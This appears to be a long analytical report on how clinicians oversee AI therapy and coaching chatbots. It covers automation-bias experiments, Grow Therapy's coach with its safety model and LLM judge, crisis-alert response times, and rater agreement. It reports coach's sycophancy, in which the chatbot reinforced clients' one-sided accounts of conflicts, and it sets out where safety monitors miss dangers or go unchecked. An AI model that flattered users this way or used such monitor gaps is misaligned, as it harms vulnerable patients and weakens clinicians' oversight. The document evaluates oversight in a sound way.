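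Therapists have some advantages over Biro's physicians. Many trained with supervisors who reviewed their sessions, so they are used to looking for badly timed remarks. A therapist who treats the patient would also know things about them that the physicians could not know about a fictitious patient. Therapists might do better than the physicians on gross errors, such as telling a patient to stop taking lithium. But two-thirds may well be too low an estimate of their miss rate on subtle errors, particularly because clinicians often disagree about whether these are errors at all.

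### Following bad advice and overlooking what nothing flagged

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies this distinction to psychologists, although most of the evidence comes from medicine. A clinician who approves drafts can make both errors at once, by sending the stomach-bug advice and not telling the parents to go to hospital. Omission is the greater danger when clinicians rely on alarms, because they may assume the patient is well if no alarm sounds.

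The best-known measurement of errors of commission comes from radiology. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the fall but did not prevent it. Because these figures compare good advice with bad advice, part of the fall comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the evidence of harm as preliminary because it rests on single studies or weak designs. Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, an error of omission.

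Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the faulty advice lowered scores only in the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

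A doctor who repeats an AI's mistake might have made it anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) checked for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the AI also produced suggestions, but the physician could not see them.

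When physicians could see the AI's main suggestion and it was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). A large part of what looks like blind trust therefore came from hard cases that misled both the physicians and the AI, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Overall, physicians did better with the AI, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it, though the simulation did not allow them to look anything up. In the easiest quarter of cases, they did about eight points worse with the AI. One of the three authors is affiliated with the product's maker.

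### Does attention fade when people read transcripts?

Biro and colleagues suggested that their physicians may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. Research on this kind of lapse began because British radar operators in the Second World War were missing submarines late in their watches. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a blank dial for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second, and the volunteers had to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Regular breaks largely prevented the decline.

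Watching a therapy conversation live is a fairly similar task, because the conversation sets the pace and a bad reply soon scrolls out of view. Someone reading a transcript afterwards can slow down, go back or take a break. Later laboratory work found the steepest declines when signals came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Transcript readers avoid the fast pace, but they still have to remember what the treatment is to judge whether a reply fits it.

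For people reading transcripts, the rarity of errors may matter more than how long they have been reading. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial baggage scans, with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they got used to answering "no" and stopped searching too early. In Biro's experiment, more than one draft in five contained a serious error, whereas Therabot's staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. If rarity affects readers of text as it affects people searching images, reviewers of a good chatbot would miss a larger share of errors than Biro's physicians did.

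That is an extrapolation, because experiments with clinicians have been too short to settle the matter. The physicians in Biro's study read 18 drafts. Cusacovich and colleagues checked whether the AI's effect changed over a physician's 20 consultations or after a busy two hours, and found no clear pattern. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study designed to track trust from case to case, used 21 consecutive vignettes. Someone approving replies for a busy therapy chatbot could get through 21 replies in ten minutes. No published experiment appears to have had clinicians spend hours reading therapy transcripts that contain a known number of errors.

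### Evidence that clinicians keep their own judgement

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Two-thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A statistical classifier did little better than guessing when used to distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a report from the notes of those who had not. If the specialists had been copying the AI, the two groups' notes should have been easier to tell apart.

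The result is reassuring about copying, but it is much weaker evidence about whether specialists catch mistakes. Nobody planted errors in the reports, and the specialists seldom disagreed with PreA where they had written something to compare. They spent about 15 seconds on each report, so some may hardly have used it. They also examined the patient themselves afterwards, which gave them an independent way to find out that a report was wrong. For example, a specialist who reads "probably gastritis" can press on the patient's abdomen. A clinician approving a chatbot's replies can check them only against the transcript, half of which the chatbot wrote.

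Sánchez describes another hopeful result, from a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds did not become more common; an increase would have suggested that radiologists were missing more.

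This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because an AI that is right often enough can improve clinicians' average performance even if they do badly whenever it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were alone. An average gain is a good reason to give clinicians an AI assistant. But someone hired to supervise an AI is there to catch its mistakes, and the experiments give much less reason to expect clinicians to do that well.

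### Few studies of psychiatrists, and fewer of psychologists

Very few of these experiments involve mental health professionals, and none described here had them correct a chatbot's messages to a patient. The closest is about prescribing. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each made 17 choices, five without help and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were bad, such as a drug poorly suited to a patient with heart disease.

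Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without help. A bad recommendation lowered the average to 0.299, while a good one raised it only to 0.384, which could be chance. Always accepting the recommendation would have scored 0.667. The clinicians' confidence in their choices barely changed. The low score without help suggests that the "right" drug was partly a matter of opinion, and opinions about a therapist's wording probably vary at least as much.

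Psychiatrists can also be too suspicious. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, had 83 Canadian psychiatrists and trainees read notes about a patient with depression, together with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Half believed an AI had produced the summary and recommendation, and half believed another psychiatrist had, but the text was identical. Participants rated the summaries lower when they thought an AI had written them, whether the summaries were good or bad. They rated the recommendations lower when they thought an AI had written them only if the recommendations were correct. The study measured ratings, not corrections, but this kind of distrust would do little for patients, because it would lead a reviewer to rewrite good replies without making bad ones easier to spot.

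The psychologists and psychotherapists who couldn't identify the AI's advice had a similar prejudice. Of these, 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written.

### What careful checking costs

Reviewers can miss mistakes because they check too little, but thorough checking takes time, and the main appeal of reviewing drafts before sending is that editing one should be quicker than writing a reply. Seegmiller and colleagues tried to estimate how much time this saves, using messages from a rural American health system. They had an LLM judge compare the AI's draft with a target, the clinician's own reply, and estimate how much of the draft the clinician would have kept and how much of the reply the draft already contained. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure.

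The best commercial model Seegmiller and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro (now an old model), scored 0.26. About 20% of its text matched what the clinician wanted, and it covered 43% of the clinician's reply. They interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing, but using one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician reduced editing by only 24%. By this measure the AI was about as useful as a colleague, and much of the remaining editing would reflect personal preference rather than error.

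The 26% estimate rests on less data than Dartmouth's announcement suggests. It comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, because the team set aside about 144,000 of the project's 146,000 conversations for training models. The team has not yet timed clinicians but plans to do so next. Timothy Burdick, a family physician on the team, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, but that rewriting three-quarters of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch. He guessed that clinicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially.

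Hospitals that already use such drafts have had mixed results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in the pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Many felt less burdened, but objective measurements did not consistently show that they saved time. In Biro's experiment, 80% of physicians also said the drafts reduced their mental workload, which may be partly because they skipped some of the checking.

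Clinicians supervising a therapy chatbot would need time to correct replies as well as read them. In the hypothetical service with 100,000 users, reading alone would take about 153,000 hours, and rewriting one reply in ten, at a minute each, would add another 43,000 hours.

### Which fixes have helped

Training clinicians is the most common proposal, but it has the least support. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and the faulty advice still misled them. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar with it at all. But the familiar group also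 chose worse drugs on average, apparently because they had learned to reject recommendations without distinguishing the good ones, which made up two-thirds of the total, from the bad.

Explanations seem more promising in theory, because a clinician who sees the AI's reasons should be able to spot a bad one. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by attaching different explanations to the AI's wrong recommendations.

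| What the clinicians saw | Average score for the drug they chose |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with a note that it used the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, with prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when the explanation cited facts about the patient, and this was the only condition in which their performance differed clearly from having no recommendation. A few true details may have made bad advice look well founded. A chatbot's replies include such details by default because they repeat what the patient has just written.

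How the advice is presented may matter more than whether it comes with reasons. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The bias disappeared from their decisions when the same AI only flagged a feature of the case and left the action to them. A finished draft is much more like a recommendation than a flag, because the reviewer can only agree or object. A clinic could show reviewers a note such as "patient reports avoiding a social event" before showing them the reply, although nobody appears to have tested this in therapy.

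A warning that points to the doubtful cases did help in a randomised trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, but the three other models did much of the detecting. If all three give a high rating to a comforting reply that encourages avoidance, the reviewer sees a green light and has less reason to read the reply closely than without the signal.

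Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by asking lay people to judge whether defendants were guilty. In the first of two experiments, 150 participants read testimony in three cases with help from a fictitious AI, which was right twice and then wrong. The wrong assessment misled participants more when they saw it before judging for themselves. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on choosing healthier meals, in which people who decided first were less likely to follow the AI's errors but still sometimes did.

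None of those participants were clinicians, but the method suits the ketoacidosis case, since a physician who had to decide first whether the child needed urgent care would have been thinking about the right question. If reviewers had to write a full reply first, the draft would save them no time. They could instead read the patient's message and click "reassure", "ask more", "challenge" or "get help now" before the draft appears. This would take a few seconds per message, and the software could hold back any draft that didn't match the reviewer's choice.

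Having a second person check every draft would still let many errors through. If two of Biro's 20 physicians, picked at random, had reviewed the ketoacidosis draft, there would be a 55% chance that both missed the error. For an error that 13 of the 20 missed, the chance would be 41%. The clinic would pay for twice the reading and still send out about half of these errors.

No trial has tested planting errors in a therapy chatbot's drafts to see whether reviewers catch them, but airports have used the idea for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and then shows the screener whether they caught them. Doing the same with a chatbot's drafts would make errors more common, which might keep reviewers searching, and it would give the clinic a miss rate, which the Therabot trial lacks. A clinic would need about 100 planted errors to measure one reviewer's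 miss rate to within ten percentage points. If one draft in fifty contained a planted error, the reviewer would have to read 5,000 drafts, or 200 an evening for 25 evenings. The software would also have to stop any planted error that the reviewer approved from reaching the patient.

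## Grow Therapy's coaching tool, where software decides what clinicians see

If clinicians miss many errors when they check everything, a company can have them check less and let software choose what they read. Grow Therapy, which connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, takes this approach to overseeing "coach", a chatbot that its clients can use between therapy sessions. A paper by Scult and colleagues, published in September 2026, describes how the company oversaw 352,649 coach conversations in ten months. All five authors have ties to Grow. Three are employees, one is an adviser who also sits on its external panel, and one is working with the company on research. They have an obvious interest in showing that their kind of oversight works, though they do report two faults that reflect badly on coach.

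### How the system works

Coach helps clients think over a session, practise skills from it and list topics for the next one. Clinical psychologists wrote its instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis. Before Grow releases new instructions, a language model tests them by playing the client for several turns. One simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they have been taking extra doses of prescribed medication. A language model then scores the conversation on 20 dimensions, according to Smalley's article *Building coach* on the company's engineering blog.

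In live use, two models receive each client message at the same time. One writes coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the second model finds a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources, including the 988 suicide hotline, and puts an alert in the therapist's online portal. The client can't use coach again until the therapist restores access, or Grow's clinical team does after a false alarm. For milder concerns, coach asks follow-up questions and suggests resources, and the conversation continues.

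Like Ash's classifier, the second model screens clients' messages but not the chatbot's replies. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference report, SonderMind, another company with an AI coach, also has separate models check the coach's replies, and its engineers accept the extra delay and cost. Grow considered adding a classifier for incoming messages but decided the delay wasn't worth it. To check the coach's replies, it relies on the LLM judge, which scores each one during the conversation.

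These scores help determine which conversations Grow's psychologists and social workers read. The clinicians give priority to conversations that set off a safety alert, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long ones than of the rest, and add a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the hypothetical case of the woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner and felt calm, her message would not set off the safety model. Whether a clinician read coach's congratulations would depend on the judge's score or on chance.

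Therapists can see their clients' chats with Grow Therapy's coach by default, along with a summary, and can switch coach off for any client. But clients can turn on a private mode. In that mode, according to *Coach*, a Grow Therapy help page for therapists, the therapist receives only the messages that the software identifies as a possible safety concern.

### The argument against reading everything

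Scult and colleagues argue that a clinician who reads hundreds of AI conversations may well overlook serious failures, because people are bad at watching for rare events. Requiring a clinician to review every reply would also undermine a tool that clients use outside office hours, and there are too few clinicians to do it. Scult and colleagues conclude that clinicians should focus on the conversations most likely to need them, and suggest that reviewing everything could even make patients less safe.

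The evidence on attention shows that reviewers would miss things, but not that they would do harm. Biro's physicians overlooked two-thirds of the errors but still caught a third, while a clinician who never opens the conversation catches none. Full review could reduce safety only if it took clinicians away from more useful work or made other people careless, for example if engineers tested less because they assumed that someone would read everything. Both are plausible, but Scult and colleagues offer no evidence of either.

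Their point about delay is convincing for review before sending, but it is no objection to a clinician reading the conversation the next day.

The claim that there are too few clinicians is weak in Grow's case. More than half of its therapists, at least 12,500, have a client who uses coach. Over ten months there were 352,649 conversations, or about 28 per therapist. Smalley counted 600,000 messages in the first 100,000 conversations, about six each. At the message lengths assumed for Therabot, reading one conversation takes about a minute, so the average therapist could read ten months of her clients' conversations with coach in half an hour. If Grow hired people to read them instead, it would need about five full-time readers, or ten if judging a conversation takes as long as reading it.

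Reading three conversations a month would not exhaust a therapist's attention, and she would know what her client was working on. But some therapists have many clients who use coach, private mode hides some of the conversations, and Grow's therapists are independent contractors who might reasonably want to be paid for reading them. Scult and colleagues don't report how many therapists currently open the conversations.

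The argument is much stronger if the number of reading hours is fixed. A team that can read only 2,000 conversations a month will find more problems by starting with the suspicious ones, and may stay more alert because problems are more common among them. This is a good reason to rank conversations, but Grow could rank them and still pay for more reading.

### Two faults that clinicians found

Grow's reviewers noticed that when clients described panic-like symptoms, the safety system interrupted them and sent them to crisis resources. People having panic attacks often believe they are dying, and seeing emergency numbers could easily reinforce that belief. The interruption would also cut short any breathing exercise they were doing.

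The company adjusted the threshold at which the system reacts to such symptoms. Scult and colleagues report that unnecessary interruptions then fell without any loss in detecting real danger, but they give no figures for either. Showing that there was no loss would require testing on many real emergencies. If the team tested the new threshold on 30 emergencies and the system caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

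False alarms are also easier to discover than missed dangers, because reviewers prioritize safety alerts. If the new threshold is too high, the software will let a dangerous conversation continue as usual, and a reviewer will probably never open it unless the LLM judge flags it. Smalley describes the judge as an extra layer for catching what the safety model misses, but nobody has published how often it does so.

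The other fault was sycophancy. When clients complained about someone in their lives, coach tended to reinforce their account instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict. The reviewers traced this partly to the long stretch of earlier messages that the software gave the model with each new one. As those messages filled with the client's version of events, coach's replies moved closer to it. Jain and colleagues had found a similar effect with stored user profiles.

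Grow shortened the history that the model receives, and coach's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. Scult and colleagues call the improvement measurable but don't give a figure. The scores probably came from an LLM judge, which may be unreliable. According to the company's launch announcement (Grow Therapy, 2026), a fifth of coach conversations are about relationships, so the fault could have affected many clients before the fix. Scult and colleagues don't say how long the fault lasted.

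This discovery is the paper's best evidence for having clinicians read conversations. A crisis alarm would not have gone off, because clients who were annoyed with a friend were in no danger. Any single conversation might have seemed merely warm, but the reviewers saw the pattern because they read conversations from many clients. A therapist who read only her own clients' chats would have been less likely to notice it, so having therapists read chats could not replace a central team.

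Shortening the coach's memory could make it miss a danger that builds up slowly, the kind that OpenAI's notes about earlier warning signs are meant to catch. Smalley writes that Grow's models receive context from past conversations. If the safety model still gets all of that context, the added risk may be small.

### Most poor conversations may go unflagged

The paper's main numerical result is that clinicians rated conversations as lower in quality about four times as often when the LLM judge had flagged them as when it had not. Scult and colleagues add that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", which may be true but doesn't follow from the ratio.

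Suppose the judge flags 5% of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians would rate 20% of the flagged conversations as poor, compared with 5% of the rest. The 5,000 flagged conversations include 1,000 poor ones, and the other 95,000 include 4,750, so about 83% of the poor conversations (4,750 of 5,750) are not flagged.

Changing the 20% and 5% makes no difference as long as the first is four times the second. If the judge flags a share *f* of all conversations, the flagged set contains 4*f* / (1 + 3*f*) of the poor ones. The judge would have to flag 20% of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones, and 50% to catch 80%.

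Grow must have the numbers to calculate this ratio for coach. The calculation requires an estimate of how often clinicians find fault with unflagged conversations, as well as the number of conversations the judge flags, which the company certainly knows. The paper gives neither figure. The result may be better than in the example, particularly if the judge flags the worst conversations and leaves mostly mediocre ones unflagged.

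The ratio could also be too high, because reviewers who know which conversations the judge has flagged will tend to look harder for faults in those. Scult and colleagues don't say whether their reviewers worked blind, as Stamatis and colleagues' reviewers did with the random Ash sample.

Clinicians were also less likely to call a low-scoring conversation problematic if the safety system had intervened in it. Scult and colleagues think that in many of these cases the intervention had already put things right. They may be correct, but the same doubt applies here, because a reviewer might relax when she sees that the software has already acted.

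### How many alarms are real

Most alarms for a rare danger are false, even when the software is accurate. Suppose a safety model flags 90% of the conversations that involve some risk (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of those that don't (its specificity). The table applies these hypothetical rates to 350,000 conversations, roughly Grow's total for ten months.

| | Risk in 1 of 1,000 conversations | Risk in 1 of 100 conversations |
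|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the risk | 350 | 3,500 |
| Real cases caught | 315 | 3,150 |
| Real cases missed | 35 | 350 |
| False alarms | 3,497 | 3,465 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 48% |
| Alarms per day | 13 | 22 |

The number of false alarms barely changes between the columns, because nearly all conversations are harmless in both. The higher rate is realistic for some dangers, since clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 1% of the random Ash sample.

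Thirteen alarms a day, 12 of them false, could cause alert fatigue, depending on who receives them. Grow sends each alert to the client's own therapist. Shared among 12,500 therapists, the alarms in the first column would reach the average therapist about once every 33 months, which is too rarely to cause fatigue. A more likely problem is that the therapist isn't expecting an alert, doesn't check the portal that evening and has never practised how to respond. A central team would get that practice, but it would also get alert fatigue.

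Grow deliberately accepts false alarms because, Smalley writes, it would rather occasionally frustrate a client than miss someone in danger. In its launch announcement, Grow said that the safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations", but it didn't explain which conversations were relevant or how reviewers had looked for missed cases. If reviewers mostly checked conversations that had set off an alarm, they would have found few of the missed cases, and readers could infer very little about the miss rate from the 99% figure. Scult and colleagues don't repeat the figure.

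Stamatis and colleagues' audit of 20,000 Ash conversations suggests some caution about Grow's safety model. Clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier had missed. The classifier had caught at most 456 of the other cases that the LLM judge flagged, so it missed at least one in seven. Ash offered crisis resources in all but three of the missed cases. But in Grow's system the therapist learns of a crisis from the safety model, so a good reply from the coaching tool would not alert them.

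### What a random sample can find

To count the misses, someone has to read conversations that nothing flagged. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a team would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance that none of them contains it is 0.9999 to the power 30,000, or about 5%. The team would need to read more if readers sometimes fail to recognise the failure. At a rate of one in 10,000, about 35 of Grow's conversations would have contained it in ten months.

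That much reading is more practical than it sounds. At a minute per conversation, it would take one person about 530 hours, or four months of work. It would also give precise estimates for more common faults. Small samples are much less informative. None of the 600 random Ash conversations contained a failure to offer crisis resources when the user needed them, but that is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.5%. At that rate, Grow's 352,649 conversations would contain about 1,760 failures.

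### Who answers an alarm at night

Suppose a client tells coach at eleven on a Friday night that she wants to die. If the safety model works, she sees the hotline number almost at once, and an alert appears in her therapist's portal. What happens next depends on when the therapist checks the portal. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* tells therapists that nobody watches the chats live, and the company's instructions for clients, *Use coach in the iOS mobile app*, warn that coach is not a crisis tool.

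The therapist has little backup. Grow Therapy's *Grow Provider Standards* describes a reply to ordinary messages within 24 hours as an understandable expectation. Therapists can ask for advice through the company's *Clinical Risk Consultation Request* form, which states that they keep full responsibility for clinical decisions. The advice service doesn't handle emergencies and usually answers within one or two business days. A notice says it closes from December 23 to January 5.

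The client also can't use the coaching tool in the meantime. Therabot, by contrast, continued the conversation during a crisis. No published trial has compared the two approaches.

Grow hasn't published how quickly its therapists respond. The most similar arrangement with published figures comes from Australian youth mental health services. *A Digital Approach for Addressing Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors* (Chong, Hickie and colleagues, 2024) describes software that placed a red triangle beside a young person's name on the clinician's dashboard when a questionnaire showed high suicidality. The services monitored the alerts only in working hours and told the young people so. Over five years the software produced 292 alerts. Clinicians resolved 76% of them, after a median of 1.9 days and a maximum of nearly 51, and left the rest open. The services didn't require clinicians to close alerts,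 so some may have phoned the person without recording it. Even so, a median of nearly two days is far too slow for someone in immediate danger.

A dedicated team can respond much faster. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes software used at Cerebral, an American telehealth company whose patients write to their care teams by chat. The software first looks for any of 275 words and phrases common in crises, such as "hopelessness". A statistical model then scores the messages that contain one, and the software posts the likely crises to a channel that crisis specialists watch. Before this system, response times averaged more than nine hours. In October 2022, the median time until a specialist had assessed a flagged message was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that delay came from the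 software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes, while the specialists usually took no more than a minute.

About 0.55% of Cerebral's 102,471 patient messages that month were crises. The system caught 97.5% of them, and 66% of its alerts were for real crises. That works out to about 27 alerts a day, nine of them false. The company had asked six staff members and other stakeholders how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. By that standard, even the alarm that is right one time in twelve would be acceptable.

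Cerebral's reported miss rate of 2.5% is probably an underestimate. The researchers counted a miss only if another employee noticed the message and passed it to the specialists, and they assumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless. Their counts also seem inconsistent, since one table lists 28 crisis messages that the word filter screened out, while the analysis of failures mentions only four. Using 28 would raise the miss rate to about 7%.

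Clinicians can respond quickly to an alert and still fail to reach the patient. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested alerts with human follow-up for Sona, a wellness chatbot. Clinicians called people who reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire. In the second of two groups, they also responded when a language model found such thoughts in a finished conversation. They first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, though in the second group the researchers could calculate this for only 91 of 284 alerts. In the first group, clinicians telephoned people who set off alerts and reached 31% of them. In the second, they also sent text messages and reached 42%.

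The clinicians worked only on weekdays, though for the second group they worked around the clock on those days. The researchers could schedule the questionnaires to fit these hours, and only three of the 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend, compared with eight of the 50 alerts from conversations. One participant set off an alert at the start of the study, and the clinicians failed to reach them by telephone, email or text. A month later the participant set off another alert, answered a text message and described a concrete plan for suicide. A clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them, and police made contact in person.

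The 650 participants in the second group, whom the researchers had selected for at least mild symptoms, generated nine or ten alerts a day, a heavy workload for such a small group. A service with 100,000 similar users would get nearly 1,500 a day. Clinicians completed 71 risk assessments in the second group and found an acute risk in only one, so they would have good reason to tire of the alerts. Most of the alerts came from a single questionnaire item that also counts passing thoughts of death, and Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving immediate calls for people who report current suicidal thoughts.

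Of the 56 people in the first group whom clinicians never reached, 48 kept using Sona, with a median of six more conversations. The chatbot could have asked them how they were or offered them a time for a call. A service that locks people out after an alert, as Grow does, can't reach them through the chatbot until someone restores their access.

Other programmes have very different response times. Modern Health, another therapy platform, asks therapists to contact a client within 72 hours of certain safety alerts. In *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, a study of app-based treatment for body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance), clinicians reached participants within hours after all but one of 12 alerts, and everyone they assessed was at low risk. Under *Study protocol*, the plan for a trial of treatment for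 mood problems around childbirth, an outside contractor makes the first three contact attempts, and the clinical team takes over if those fail.

Grow could similarly send alerts to a staffed team that calls the client and leaves the follow-up to the therapist. At 13 or even 22 alarms a day, the calls would not take long. The main cost would be round-the-clock cover, which needs at least four full-time people, a modest number for a company of Grow's size.

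### What the paper leaves out

Scult and colleagues advise therapists to ask any company that offers an AI tool how often people review conversations and how the company selects them. For coach, they explain only the selection. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, says that clinicians review "a portion" of all interactions. Grow's help page tells therapists that a small team may read messages on rare occasions, while its resource hub mentions routine reviews. These descriptions can all be true, since the team may read messages routinely but rarely read any one client's. However, the portion could be 10% or 0.1%. The white paper also gives no miss rate for the safety model or the LLM judge, no count of alerts, and no response time for therapists who receive them.

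It also does not report whether clients got better. The LLM judge found that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations and that they seemed more motivated by the end in 64.9%. Ramotar and colleagues call such results early signals, not clinical proof. They are also a poor way to catch the fault that Grow's own reviewers found, because a client who complains about her sister and is told she is completely right may well end the conversation in a better mood.

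Grow is unusually well placed to find out more. Several of the insurers it works with require therapists to have clients regularly complete questionnaires for depression, such as the PHQ-9, and for anxiety. Nearly 80,000 clients used the coaching tool in its first five months. Because Grow introduced the tool gradually, it could compare questionnaire scores, emergency visits and therapy dropout rates between clients who got access early and similar clients who were still waiting. In its white paper, Grow promises continued evaluation but does not mention such a study.

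## Two studies of whether clinicians agree on what a harmful reply is

Grow's figures on poor conversations depend on what its clinicians consider poor, and every other form of supervision also depends on clinicians' judgment. A clinician who sees nothing wrong with a reply will approve it, however carefully she reads it. If experts judge the same reply differently, what a service catches depends partly on who is on duty. Two studies published in 2026 measured how much experts agree about chatbots' replies to people in distress, and they got almost opposite results.

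### How to measure agreement

Suppose two clinicians rate three replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The first clinician gives them 5, 4 and 3, and the second gives them 3, 2 and 1. They rank the replies in the same order, but the first scores each one two points higher.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Here the variance is 1 between the replies' average scores and 2 between the two clinicians' averages, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor.

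Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement about each reply with the disagreement between scores paired at random. The clinicians' scores for a reply always differ by two points, a squared difference of 4. Two scores drawn at random from all six also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha is 1 − 4/4, or zero. By convention, an alpha below about 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. Alpha can also be negative. If one clinician gave every reply a 4 and the other gave every reply a 2, alpha would approach −1 as the number of replies grew, even though neither clinician had rated any reply higher than another.

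### Three psychiatrists and 360 single replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts and delusions to ADHD. Some users described their symptoms openly and others only hinted at them. Four models, all now old, wrote 90 replies each. Three psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored all 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model had written them.

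Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest for boundaries and disclaimers, at 0.087. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm, which is probably the factor that matters most to a supervisor. At that level, a service would need to average ratings from about seven psychiatrists per reply to reach 0.60, which researchers call good.

When scoring boundaries, one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another, Rater A, used only 3, 4 and 5. A clinic that corrected every reply scored 2 or lower would correct at least 332 replies if Rater C scored them and none if Rater A did.

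Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Scores for replies that might support suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the three raters' mean, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The 0.14-point difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations as about those concerning suicide.

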